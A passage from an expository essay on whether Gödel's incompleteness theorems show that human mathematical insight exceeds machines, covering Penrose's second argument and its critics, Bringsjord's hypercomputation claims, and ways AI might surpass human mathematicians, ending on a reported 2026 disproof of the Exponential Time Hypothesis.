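You can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Similarly, the idealised mathematician could know that some machine is a perfect match without being able to identify it. Lucas and Penrose's first argument can rule out only the claim in the last row, which mechanists don't need. Penrose needed assumptions beyond EAT to refute mechanism itself.

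### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's new argument is near the end of a long chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, partly in an imaginary dialogue with a robot, and most of the book's reviewers overlooked it. Penrose (1996) restated it in his reply to them. In the version below, "I" is the idealised mathematician:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures every method of proof open to humans.
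2. My methods prove only truths. So if I am F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". We are supposing that this axiom is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound system gives another sound system. So F′ is sound.
4. F′ therefore has a Gödel sentence, G(F′), which is true but which F′ cannot prove.
5. I have now proved that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. I did this by my own methods, so if I am F, then F can prove it too.
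6. F′ can prove everything that F can, and it also has the axiom "I am F". Putting these together, F′ can prove G(F′).
7. This contradicts line 4, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system, so none of them captures my methods.

The consistency objection to the first argument doesn't apply to the second, because the mathematician never has to examine F. If F is the mathematician's own system, and they trust their methods, they can conclude that F is sound however complicated it is.

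Chalmers used a stronger supposition in line 1, "I know that I am F". On that version, the contradiction shows only that I can't know that I am F. He thought even this would threaten AI, because scientists could then never discover by experiment which system a person is. Penrose replied that he needed only the supposition "I am F". If he is right, I cannot be F, whether or not I know it.

### Chalmers's diagnosis

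Chalmers saw no quick way to refute the argument, though he admitted that he was tempted to ask why F could not go through the same reasoning. He came to suspect the part of line 2 that says the mathematician is certain of being consistent. He argued that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, without any claim about machines.

Consider a reasoner who knows Peano arithmetic and can reason about their own beliefs. Chalmers makes four assumptions:

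- If the reasoner can establish a statement, they can also establish that they believe it.
- The reasoner knows that they believe the simple logical consequences of their beliefs.
- The reasoner knows that whenever they believe something, they believe that they believe it.
- The reasoner is certain that they never believe a contradiction.

By the method that Gödel used for his own sentence, we can construct a sentence H that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe H. The reasoner can then argue as follows:

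1. Suppose that I believed H. I would also believe that I believe it. But I know that H is true only if I don't believe it, so I would believe that I don't. I would then believe a contradiction.
2. I am certain that I never believe a contradiction. So I do not believe H.
3. H is true exactly when I do not believe it, so H is true.
4. I have just established H, so I believe it. This contradicts line 2.

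Chalmers adapted this derivation from a result related to Löb's theorem, on the suggestion of Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's commentators. It does not assume that the reasoner's beliefs are the output of a program, so a being with non-computational insight would run into the same contradiction. Penrose blamed the contradiction in his own argument on the supposition "I am F", but Chalmers's derivation produces a very similar one without it. Chalmers concluded that we may well be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty. Someone could instead reject one of the first three assumptions, but they look harmless and Penrose relied on them too.

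Penrose thought that this went too far, since mathematicians do trust their methods of proof. He suggested limiting the kind of statement the reasoner asserts. For example, a reasoner might assert every true statement of the form "this computation never halts", and nothing else. The reasoner can privately reflect that all these assertions are true, and no contradiction follows, because H is not about whether a computation halts and so the reasoner never has to assert it.

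Penrose's example shows that a reasoner can trust their own assertions without contradiction, but his argument still fails. In line 5, F has to prove "if I am F, then G(F′) is true", which is not a statement that a computation never halts. This statement is one of the private reflections that Penrose wanted to keep out of the reasoner's assertions. If F leaves these reflections out, line 6 fails, and if F includes them, F loses the restriction that prevented a contradiction in Penrose's example.

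### The paradox of truth

In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reconstructs the argument in symbols and finds that it needs two rules about provability. The first is that whatever the idealised mathematician can prove is true. The second is that once we have proved a statement, we may conclude that the mathematician can prove it. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these rules, though both seem obvious, contradict each other when they apply to every sentence, including sentences about provability. We can derive anything from contradictory premises, so it is no surprise that Penrose could derive the falsity of mechanism.

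Stern also considers limiting the two rules to statements of arithmetic, which would avoid the contradiction. The argument would then fail at lines 3 and 5, because "I am F" is a statement about what the mathematician can prove, not a statement of arithmetic.

A second reconstruction uses truth explicitly. It needs these principles, among others:

- If we can assert a statement, we can assert that it is true.
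- Anything that follows from true statements is true.
- A statement of arithmetic is true exactly when what it states is the case.

These principles also lead to a contradiction, by the Liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not true". If L held, it would be true by the first principle, and so L would not hold. So L does not hold, which means that L is true. We have also proved "not L", so "not L" is true as well. L and "not L" together imply every sentence, including 0 = 1, so "0 = 1" is true by the second principle, and 0 = 1 follows by the third.

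Stern concludes that Penrose's argument relies on a naive notion of truth and is incoherent. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, similarly finds that the premises are inconsistent if truth and knowability apply without restriction, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions.

This criticism is more damaging than the consistency objection. A critic of the first argument can accept its logic and doubt one premise, but the second argument's premises cannot all be true. Penrose could still hope that logicians will find a better theory of truth in which some version of the argument works, which is close to what Gödel had predicted.

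### Koellner's results in DTK

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examined whether the argument works in DTK, a formal system built to avoid these paradoxes. DTK extends a theory of truth that Feferman published in 2008. Its notion of truth applies even to sentences that contain the word "true", which Penrose's argument requires and EAT does not offer. The paradoxes don't arise because DTK also has a notion of a determinate statement, one that is capable of being true or false. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain the main rules:

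- Every statement of arithmetic is determinate. Paradoxical sentences such as L are not.
- If a statement is true, we can assert it. To go the other way, from asserting a statement to calling it true, we must first know that it is determinate.
- Whatever the idealised mathematician can prove is the case.
- If DTK proves a statement, and also proves that it is determinate, we may conclude that the mathematician can prove it.

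The Liar argument now fails at its first step, because L is indeterminate and so we can't infer "L is true" from L. According to Koellner, Penrose's argument fails for the same reason. Line 3 treats "I am F" as true, and line 5 assumes that F can prove a statement about "I am F". If "I am F" covers everything the mathematician can prove in the language of DTK, including statements about truth and provability, then it is indeterminate and neither step is legitimate.

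Gödel's disjunction can still be proved in DTK, as Koellner showed. But he also showed that, if DTK is correct about arithmetic, neither half can be proved or refuted there. The rules of DTK therefore don't settle whether the mathematician surpasses every machine, or whether there are absolutely undecidable statements. These results still hold when stronger principles about provability are added, and Koellner gives reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help. Raatikainen reports that Koellner has even suggested that the two halves may themselves be absolutely undecidable on some interpretations.

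An independence result of this kind depends on the chosen axioms. Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, derives the first half of the disjunction from KF, a well-known rival theory of truth. In KF the Liar sentence L is neither true nor false, and "L or not L" is not true either. The idealised mathematician proves only truths, and so cannot prove "L or not L". But every formal system that uses ordinary logic proves it, so no such system proves exactly what the mathematician proves.

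This gives opponents of mechanism much less than they wanted. The mathematician differs from the machine by failing to prove something that the machine proves, and that statement has nothing to do with numbers. In KF, we cannot even call the conclusion true. In his paper on Penrose, Stern himself calls this kind of argument unconvincing because it exploits a pathological feature of the theory.

### A partial repair

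Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the two steps that Koellner rejected. They read "I am F" more narrowly, as the claim that F and the mathematician can prove the same statements of arithmetic. This claim is determinate, so both steps become legitimate.

The conclusion also becomes weaker. Corradini and Galvan show that if a formal system matches the mathematician in arithmetic, then the mathematician knows at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive. They do not show that every formal system misses some arithmetical statement that people can know. A truth outside arithmetic might look like line 5 of Penrose's argument, "If I am F, then G(F′) is true," which is partly about what the mathematician can prove and so is not purely about numbers.

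Corradini and Galvan regard this as clear evidence that mind and machine are different. But it does not count against mechanism as Gödel and Koellner discussed it, which concerns only mathematics. Even if Corradini and Galvan are right, a program could still prove every theorem of arithmetic that any human could ever prove.

### What each half would mean for superintelligence

Suppose Gödel was right to accept the first half of the disjunction and reject the second. The idealised mathematician could then prove every truth of arithmetic, which no superintelligence that was a sound program could do. Such a program could still far surpass living mathematicians.

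The first half of the disjunction means only that no machine matches the mathematician exactly, although Gödel wrote that in this case the mind "infinitely surpasses" every finite machine. If the second half is also true, a program whose axioms include an absolutely undecidable truth can prove something that the mathematician cannot, even if it cannot prove other things that the mathematician can.

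If the first half is false, mechanism is true, and the second half must be true. Some program could then match all human mathematical insight. A better program would also exist, at least in the abstract, because adding an absolutely undecidable truth to the first program's axioms would keep it sound. But Gödel's reasoning gives no method for finding such a truth, and a program that improved itself by guessing new axioms might add a false one.

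People would also have trouble trusting a program that went beyond them in this way. If the idealised mathematician could prove that a program is sound, they could check its proof of any theorem and accept the theorem as true. So if a program proves something that the mathematician can never prove, the mathematician cannot prove that the program is sound. Corradini and Galvan make the stronger claim that the mathematician cannot even know that such a program is consistent. But they wrongly assume in their proof that a consistent system proves only true statements of arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, we can add the false axiom that it is inconsistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem the resulting system is still consistent.

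If the idealised mathematician accepts the usual axioms of set theory, this problem doesn't arise for theorems that a superintelligence proves from them, because the mathematician could find the same proofs. It would arise if the superintelligence relied on a new axiom that no human could justify. Lean could check every step from that axiom to the theorem, but people would have no proof that the axiom was true.

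## The view that no succession of machines could reach the human mind

People might create a superintelligence indirectly, by writing a program that writes a better one, which writes a better one still. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, believes that the human mind can do things no Turing machine can, and argues that if so, no such succession of programs can reach it. Unlike Lucas, he accepts calling the mind an information processor, but he thinks it is a more powerful kind than any computer.

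This extra power is called hypercomputation. Bringsjord (2009), in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, defines it as computing functions on the whole numbers that no Turing machine can compute, such as the busy beaver function. Making a machine faster doesn't change which functions it can compute, and standard quantum computers, though fast at some tasks, compute no new functions either. Bringsjord therefore dismisses forecasts of superhuman AI that rely on better hardware. He said in Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022) that they reflect "some kind of fetish".

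### Programs that write programs

A program that writes programs can produce only what some program could already compute. To see why, call the program that people write P₀. It prints the text of P₁, which prints the text of P₂, and so on. Suppose that a later program, Pₖ, could compute BB(n) for every n. Then we could write a program Q that takes a number n and does this:

1. Run P₀ until it has printed P₁.
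2. Run P₁ until it has printed P₂, and continue in this way until the text of Pₖ appears.
3. Run Pₖ on n and report the answer.

Q is possible because Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can run any program whose text it receives. If Pₖ could compute the busy beaver function, Q could too, but no program can, so Pₖ can't either. This also follows directly from the fact that Pₖ is itself a program, but Q shows how little the rewriting adds in principle, because P₀ with a few extra instructions and enough time can do everything that Pₖ can.

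The succession might also go on forever, but one program could still print every theorem that any program in it ever prints. In each round, it would run every program it has obtained so far for a few more steps and add any new program that one of them has printed. Random choices don't help either. If a program that flips coins gives the right answer more than half the time, an ordinary program can find that answer by going through the possible sequences of flips until one answer accounts for more than half of them.

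The proof assumes that a machine has to commit to an answer. Without this assumption, a succession of machines can converge on something that none of them can compute. Suppose machine number t runs every n-state Turing machine for t steps and reports the longest run among those that have halted. For any n, every machine from some point onwards reports BB(n) correctly, though we have no general way to tell when that point has come. Bringsjord counts "trial-and-error machines", which revise their answers like this, among the first hypercomputing machines described. By that standard, an endless succession of ordinary computers can hypercompute. The human mind would stay out of its reach only if people could know when an answer is final.

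### The argument against the singularity

Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, asked what grounds there are for expecting a singularity, in which machines become more intelligent than people and build ever more intelligent successors. They published an abstract in 2011 and the full chapter, with Paul Bello as a third author, in 2012. They identified three possible grounds for believing in a momentous event that no one has seen: deductive argument, direct perception, and faith without evidence or even against it, which philosophers call fideism. They found the deductive arguments unsound. They also thought direct perception counted against the singularity, because a sharp toddler could hold a conversation far better than any computer at the time.

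The comparison with toddlers is out of date, since AI systems now converse fluently. The three categories of proof, perception and faith are also too few, because most forecasts rely on trends and probabilities, which fit none of them.

Chalmers's deductive argument has three premises: there will be human-level AI; if there is, there will be AI that exceeds human intelligence; and if there is that, there will be AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. The 2012 chapter tests the first premise with three assumptions: people are at least as powerful as infinite-time Turing machines (a mathematical model of computers that can keep working after infinitely many steps), AI systems are ordinary Turing machines, and the process of creating them is computable. If all three hold, AI can never reach the human level.

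This supposition was meant to show that human-level AI is not certain, not that it is impossible. The reasoning is valid, but almost any prediction about technology fails in some consistent scenario. Chalmers had argued that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless something such as a catastrophe prevents it. The mere possibility that people are infinite-time machines is a weak reason to doubt this.

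One of the chapter's two replies is by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who introduced the term "singularity" in this sense. The chapter complains that no one could explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence, and it does not accept speed as an answer. Vinge agreed that running the software of 2012 very fast would be an absurd answer. He proposed instead imagining a program that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and then running it much faster. He called the result "weak superhumanity" because he expected real superhuman intelligence to involve much more.

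This answers the complaint well enough, since a program that did a century of a good mathematician's work every week would be superhuman in any ordinary sense. It does not answer the supposition about infinite-time machines, because passing the Turing test would not show that the program can compute everything a person can. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so a big enough table of replies could reproduce the person's side of it even if the person hypercomputes. Bringsjord had conceded in 1992 that machines would pass the test one day.

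The other reply is by the futurist Michael Anissimov, who saw no basis for claiming that people exceed Turing machines. He thought that Occam's razor and decades of cognitive science favoured treating the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. He also argued that intelligence consists of fuzzy algorithms, so by the Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine can run it. But this assumes that intelligence consists of algorithms, which is the point in dispute. He can fairly demand evidence from anyone who believes that minds hypercompute, but the chapter only had to suppose that they do.

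Bringsjord drew a stronger conclusion in a companion paper, *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012). According to Chalmers's published reply, in *The Singularity*, Bringsjord mainly argued that a system at the level of Turing machines can never create one above that level, so no succession of machines can get from ordinary AI to AI far beyond people. Chalmers raised what seems a decisive objection, that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If human minds are at the level of Turing machines, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that level.

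Bringsjord also argued that AI cannot even reach the human level, because people can hypercompute (compute things that no Turing machine can) and AI cannot. His argument depends on whether people do hypercompute.

### The case for hypercomputing minds

In *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004) say that the earlier arguments from Gödel's theorem, by Gödel, Lucas and Penrose, all fail. They argue instead from what is possible. A mathematical reviewer of the paper summarized their argument as follows. No Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem. But we can imagine a person performing infinitely many steps in a finite time, so a person could possibly solve it. If a person were a Turing machine, the same things would be possible for both, so a person is not a Turing machine.

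But we can imagine a laptop doing this too. Its first step would take one second, its second step half a second, its third a quarter, and so on, so it would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds. By the same reasoning, laptops are not Turing machines either. That may be true of physical laptops in some strict sense, but it gives us no reason to expect one to solve the halting problem.

Bringsjord and his colleague Michael Zenzen had argued at length in *Superminds* (2003) that human minds hypercompute. Part of their case concerns infinitary reasoning, which deals with infinitely many steps or infinitely long statements. For example, one rule that logicians study lets you conclude that every number has a property once you have a separate proof for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on without end. Someone who could use this rule without restriction could establish every truth of arithmetic.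 In 2009 Bringsjord added that mathematicians routinely reason about uncomputable functions, using notation that the languages of Turing machines cannot directly represent.

But reasoning about an infinite object takes only finitely many steps. Mathematicians can prove something for every number with one general argument. The proof that no program computes the busy beaver function fits on a page, and Lean could check it. Bringsjord expected many AI researchers to say that such notation can be rewritten in a form that computers can handle, but he doubted that this would preserve its meaning. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that people can compute the functions they talk about.

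His empirical evidence was that, as Descartes had predicted, no machine had yet matched the flexibility of human reason. In 2009 that could equally have meant that nobody had written a good enough program.

### Endless progress on the busy beaver function

*A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (Bringsjord, Kellett and colleagues, 2006) starts from a remark by Gödel. Turing had assumed that a finite mind can have only finitely many distinguishable states. Gödel accepted this for each stage, but saw no reason why the number of states should not "converge to infinity" as the mind develops.

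The 2006 argument makes this idea more precise with Σ(n), the largest number of 1s that any halting n-state machine leaves on a tape of 0s. The two-state machine described earlier leaves four, and Σ(2) is indeed 4. Like BB(n), Σ(n) is uncomputable. Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, reduces the argument to two claims that cannot both be true:

- **Progress:** if the human mind can compute Σ(n), it can eventually compute Σ(n + 1).
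- **Computationalism:** every person is a Turing machine whose complexity is below some fixed limit.

People have worked out Σ(1). If the progress claim is true, they can go on to Σ(2), Σ(3) and every later value. No machine with a fixed number of states can do that. By definition, a machine with k states that starts on a blank tape leaves at most Σ(k) 1s, so it can never write Σ(k + 1) as a row of 1s. Giving the machine n as input only postpones the failure, because a few extra states are enough to write n on the tape.

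The limit on complexity stops the mechanist from replying that a person becomes a bigger machine at each stage. But the limit matters less than it seems to, because machines can grow too. A single program that could produce every stage of the mind's growth could do everything the growing mind does. So Gödel's developing mind surpasses machines only if no program could reproduce its development.

Bringsjord, Kellett and colleagues intended the argument to be "formidable, not conclusive". It is valid, but granting the progress claim already means granting that people surpass every machine. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, the logician Harvey Friedman proved that ZFC can establish the value of BB(n) exactly when it can prove that every n-state machine that runs forever does so. A sound formal system can establish only finitely many values, so people would have to keep finding new axioms forever,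 without ever relying on a false one that gave them a wrong value. No program could list those axioms, because a program that did could also compute the values.

The few values that people have established so far don't support it either, because a program could store them, as it could any finite record.

*A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem* (Kellett, 2005), a master's thesis that Bringsjord supervised, offers more direct evidence. Kellett used a variant in which a machine either writes or moves at each step, so his Busy Beaver values differ from the standard ones. His program settled every case up to four states but could not classify 98 of the five-state machines. He examined these by eye and judged that they all run forever, because their tapes showed patterns such as "nested Christmas trees" and "resetting counters". He believed that visual reasoning cannot be reduced to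 manipulating symbols, and concluded that he had gone beyond the limits of Turing machines.

Kellett had gone beyond one program. It already contained routines for detecting simpler Christmas trees and counters, and anyone who can describe a new pattern exactly can write a routine for that too. There is no best program for recognising machines that never halt, though Kellett's comparison between people and programs assumed there was one. Every such program that makes no mistakes misses some machine that never halts, and we can improve it by adding that machine to a list. Kellett acknowledged that his work did not place human ability above all Turing machines.

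He also considered the largest number anyone has conceived of so far, the largest anyone will have conceived of in 1,000 years, and so on. He found it hard to believe that this sequence could not outgrow the busy beaver function. But a person can conceive of Σ(1,000,000) by writing down its name without knowing its value, and a computer can print the same name.

Hertel's own results suggest that computers can take over much of the pattern-finding. Earlier methods could not determine whether 1,676,482 five-state machines halt. He encoded their tapes as pairs of numbers, looked for formulas for how the numbers grew, and used automated proofs by induction to show that 1,468,620 of the machines never halt. Hertel presented this as evidence for hypercomputing minds, though an ordinary computer did the proofs.

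Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of his side of a proposed debate book with Bringsjord, notes that no argument that cognition is uncomputable is as generally accepted as the halting-problem proof. This fairly describes the arguments above.

### Could a machine use the same physics?

If people do hypercompute, and do it with their brains, then some physical process in the brain does what no Turing machine can. Chalmers saw no obvious reason why engineers could not build the same process into an artificial system. That system would not be a Turing machine, but it could still be a superintelligence.

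He added that an ordinary AI system might build such a device itself. The proof about programs that write programs covers only what a program can do with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. Suppose there were a crystal that glowed when struck n times if and only if Turing machine number n halts. No program could predict the glow for every n, but a program could control a robot that finds the crystal and attaches a light sensor to it, creating a successor that consists of a program and the crystal.

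Nobody has found such a crystal. Theorists have described several other kinds of hypercomputer, each with a feature that engineers don't know how to provide:

| Design | What it would need |
|---|---|
| A computer whose steps keep getting faster | Infinitely many steps in a finite time |
| A neural network with connection strengths that are arbitrary real numbers | Strengths that are exact to infinitely many digits |
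| A computer that sends its answer to someone falling into a rotating black hole | Endless running time for the computer, and a spacetime in which the traveller can receive the signal after a finite time |

*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* concludes that performing infinitely many steps in this way is impossible in the actual world. Bringsjord regarded it as an open question whether some exotic form of quantum computation could exceed the Turing limit.

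Engineers would also struggle to confirm that a hypercomputer worked. If it reported that a certain machine never halts, they could not check this by waiting, and any finite list of correct answers could also come from an ordinary program that had them stored. It would be hard to test whether people hypercompute for the same reasons.

Bringsjord has another way to resist Chalmers's suggestion. He has argued elsewhere that brains are no more powerful than Turing machines, and that people cannot be physical because they hypercompute. On this view, the brain contains no special physics for engineers to copy. Few people who work on AI would accept that people are not physical. They could equally argue that if people are physical and brains are no more powerful than Turing machines, then people do not hypercompute.

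But if Bringsjord is right about people, it is harder to assume that they build machines by a computable process. Someone who could work out every busy beaver value could keep passing new values to a machine, and together they would have the person's mathematical reach and the machine's speed. Vinge expected teams of people and computers to become ever more powerful, and thought they might bring about the singularity.

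## The view that machines can go far beyond human mathematicians

If people cannot hypercompute, some program could in principle match their mathematical insight. Many AI researchers accept this and also think human mathematicians are nowhere near the upper limit of such insight. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition of a machine beyond the human level in 1965. He called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

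Good's definition requires the machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, so a program that proved more than all mathematicians together but was hopeless at history would fall short. The definition is about performance, so the machine doesn't have to be conscious or compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good predicted an "intelligence explosion".

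### Two replies to Penrose

The main reason to think insight is computable is that people seem to do mathematics with their brains, and nobody has found a process in the brain that a computer could not simulate, given enough time and memory. This is not a proof, because an undiscovered process like the one Penrose proposed might exist. But anyone who thinks insight is not computable needs a good argument, and Penrose believed Gödel's theorem supplied one.

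John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, suggested that Penrose may have thought his own reasoning more powerful than a program's partly because he denied programs two kinds of reasoning that he used himself. McCarthy (1995) pointed out in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* that Penrose reasons about formal systems in general but never considers a program that does the same. Programs can also reason nonmonotonically, drawing conclusions that later information may overturn. People do this when they prefer the simplest explanation of something, and McCarthy thought mathematicians had accepted the axiom of choice, one of the axioms of ZFC, this way.

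This is relevant to the consistency objection. People usually believe that a system is consistent because they understand it well and nobody has found a contradiction. A program could form the same belief on the same evidence and, like them, could be wrong.

McCarthy also noted that a robot can run Gödel's construction on its own system or on the system of the person it is arguing with. His imagined opponent answers that there is a limit to how many times the robot can repeat this, and that a person could find it by inspecting the robot's program. But to go past the limit, the person would have to prove that certain infinite orderings have no infinite descending sequence, and McCarthy asked which axioms the person would use to prove this.

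The roboticist Hans Moravec replied with *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a dialogue between Penrose and a robot from the future. The robot offers the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence", which is much like Whiteley's sentence about Lucas. Penrose objects that his own Gödel sentence is precise and the robot's is not. The robot answers that Penrose has never seen his sentence, only a name for it, because the program it describes grew through decades of machine learning and is too long to read in a lifetime.

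In the dialogue, the robot says that human minds combine a weak general reasoner with a powerful mechanism that evolved to deal with everyday objects, so mathematicians do well where they can picture things and much worse elsewhere. Moravec's robots can picture any kind of mathematical space, so they see relationships in many dimensions as easily as people see shapes in two or three.

The robots are fiction, but the point about evolution is good. Penrose himself had argued that our ancestors' survival never depended on advanced mathematics. If so, natural selection never pushed human mathematical ability towards a maximum, and it would be a strange coincidence if people were close to one.

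### Speed, numbers and quality

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could exceed human intelligence. It could do what a human mind does, but much faster. It could consist of so many minds working together that they far outperform any existing group. Or it could think at least as fast as people do, and far better.

Bostrom calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Mathematics would benefit more than most sciences, because a mathematician doesn't have to wait for experiments. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips go through billions of cycles. This suggests that brains are far from the physical limit on speed, though it doesn't show that a computer could run a mind ten million times faster, since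 simulating one firing might take a huge number of cycles.

A trained program can be copied in minutes, whereas a mathematician needs decades of education. Having many copies helps most when a problem splits into parts. *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI used vast teams of AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and that its staff passed key ideas between the teams. The company said that this took 88 hours. But extra copies are not much use when each step of a proof depends on the one before, and copies of the same program may all overlook the same idea.

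Quality is harder to describe, because nobody can give an example of a thought that is beyond people. Bostrom compared the gap to the one between people and other animals. No number of chimpanzees, however fast they thought, would discover calculus. A mathematician with this advantage might see immediately which definition makes a difficult problem easy, when people would need a century of failed attempts to find it. Bostrom thought a system with any one of the three advantages could eventually build systems with the other two.

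### Long proofs and small memories

A system with only human methods could still prove far more than people, because some theorems have only very long proofs. No program can calculate, from the length of a theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, we could decide whether any statement is a theorem by checking every possible proof up to that limit. We could then solve the halting problem, because a sound system such as Peano arithmetic proves that a machine halts if and only if it really does halt.

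Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that you can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red and blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. Each step is easy, but someone who read ten characters a second without a break would need more than 600,000 years to read them all.

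People can also hold only about four items in mind at once, according to a common estimate by psychologists. Mathematicians get round this by writing things down and by packing complicated ideas into definitions that they can treat as single items. A machine could keep a whole library of results in view and compare any two of them. Both limits constrain living mathematicians, though they wouldn't constrain an idealised one.

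### Gödel's speed-up theorem

A stronger formal system can prove more theorems, and Gödel announced in 1936 that it can also give much shorter proofs of theorems that the weaker system already has. His theorem covers the sequence that starts with first-order arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, and goes on to second-order arithmetic, third-order arithmetic and so on. Call one of these systems F and the next one F′. For any function f that a program can compute, there are infinitely many theorems of F for which

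$$\text{shortest proof in } F \;>\; f(\text{shortest proof in } F').$$

For example, if f(L) is $2^L$, some theorem has a proof of length L in F′ but no proof of length $2^L$ or less in F. Gödel measured length in lines, but the result also holds when we count symbols.

For example, we can use Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences to construct the sentence S, "Peano arithmetic has no proof of S with fewer than $10^{1000}$ symbols." We assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

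1. Suppose that S did have such a short proof. Peano arithmetic could check this proof by calculation, and so prove that S is false. It would then be inconsistent.
2. So S has no short proof. This is exactly what S says, so S is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove S by going through every string of fewer than $10^{1000}$ symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of S. By step 2, any proof it has must contain at least $10^{1000}$ symbols.
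4. Second-order arithmetic can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and can then prove S by following steps 1 and 2. This proof is short enough to write down.

We can replace $10^{1000}$ with a vastly larger number, and the proof in second-order arithmetic gets only slightly longer.

The philosopher George Boolos found a less artificial example in 1987. He defined a function f by three rules:

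$$f(n, 1) = 2 \qquad f(1, x+1) = f(1, x) + 2 \qquad f(n+1, x+1) = f(n, f(n+1, x))$$

The function f(n, x) doubles x when n is 1, gives $2^x$ when n is 2, and gives a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, when n is 3. If 1 has some property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then f(5, 5) has it too. Proving this takes about a page in second-order logic, which can generalise about properties as well as individual things, but in first-order logic, which can only generalise about individual things, the proof needs more symbols than the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

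In 2023 Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues reported that automated theorem provers could find a short proof of Boolos's example once people had supplied suitable definitions. Much of the insight in a short proof lies in choosing those definitions.

People can also use second-order logic, so the speed-up theorem does not by itself favour machines. It shows that two reasoners who could both prove a theorem in principle may have very different chances of ever doing so. A machine that found a good new axiom might settle ordinary questions that humans could not settle before the Sun burned out. A false axiom, though, could also give it short proofs of false statements.

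### Gödel's letter and the cost of finding proofs

A short proof is useful only if someone can find it. In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how many steps the best possible machine would need to decide whether a given formula has a proof of n symbols. Trying every string of n symbols always works, but with 100 different symbols there are $10^{2000}$ strings of length 1,000. Gödel thought some machine might need only about n² steps, which is a million for a proof of that length.

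Gödel wrote that such a machine could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. You would pick an n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. He wrote this five years after the lecture in which he presented his disjunction, so he evidently saw no conflict between believing in the power of the mind and handing most of its mathematical work to a machine.

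Gödel's question is close to what computer scientists now call P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, because the proof is the certificate. P = NP would mean that whenever we can check answers in polynomial time, we can also find them in polynomial time.

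Finding a good answer and proving that it is best can take very different amounts of work. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of Keld Helsgaun, who found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Anyone with the data could check its length. Showing that no shorter trip existed took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

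Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are, no program can find every short proof in polynomial time. That would rule out Gödel's machine, but machines could still overtake human mathematicians. If insight is computable, the same limit applies to humans, who regularly miss short proofs. If P = NP, Gödel's machine might exist, although a program that took $n^{100}$ steps would be too slow to use.

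### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is one of the central problems in NP. You have n on-off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. For example, a rule might be that at least one of these holds: switch 4 is off, switch 7 is on, or switch 9 is on. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. The colouring problem above is an example, with one switch per number. One rule is that at least one of 3, 4 and 5 is red, another is that at least one of them is blue, and every other triple has two rules like these. Any problem in NP, including Gödel's question about proofs, can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time.

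On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, state it, is that for some fixed ε greater than 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time. (The O means "up to a constant factor".) Trying every setting takes $2^n$ attempts. Better methods were already known, but according to ETH they could only reduce the n in the exponent to some fixed fraction of n. Anthropic announced its own disproof on the same day. Both companies claim an algorithm with a running time of

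$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

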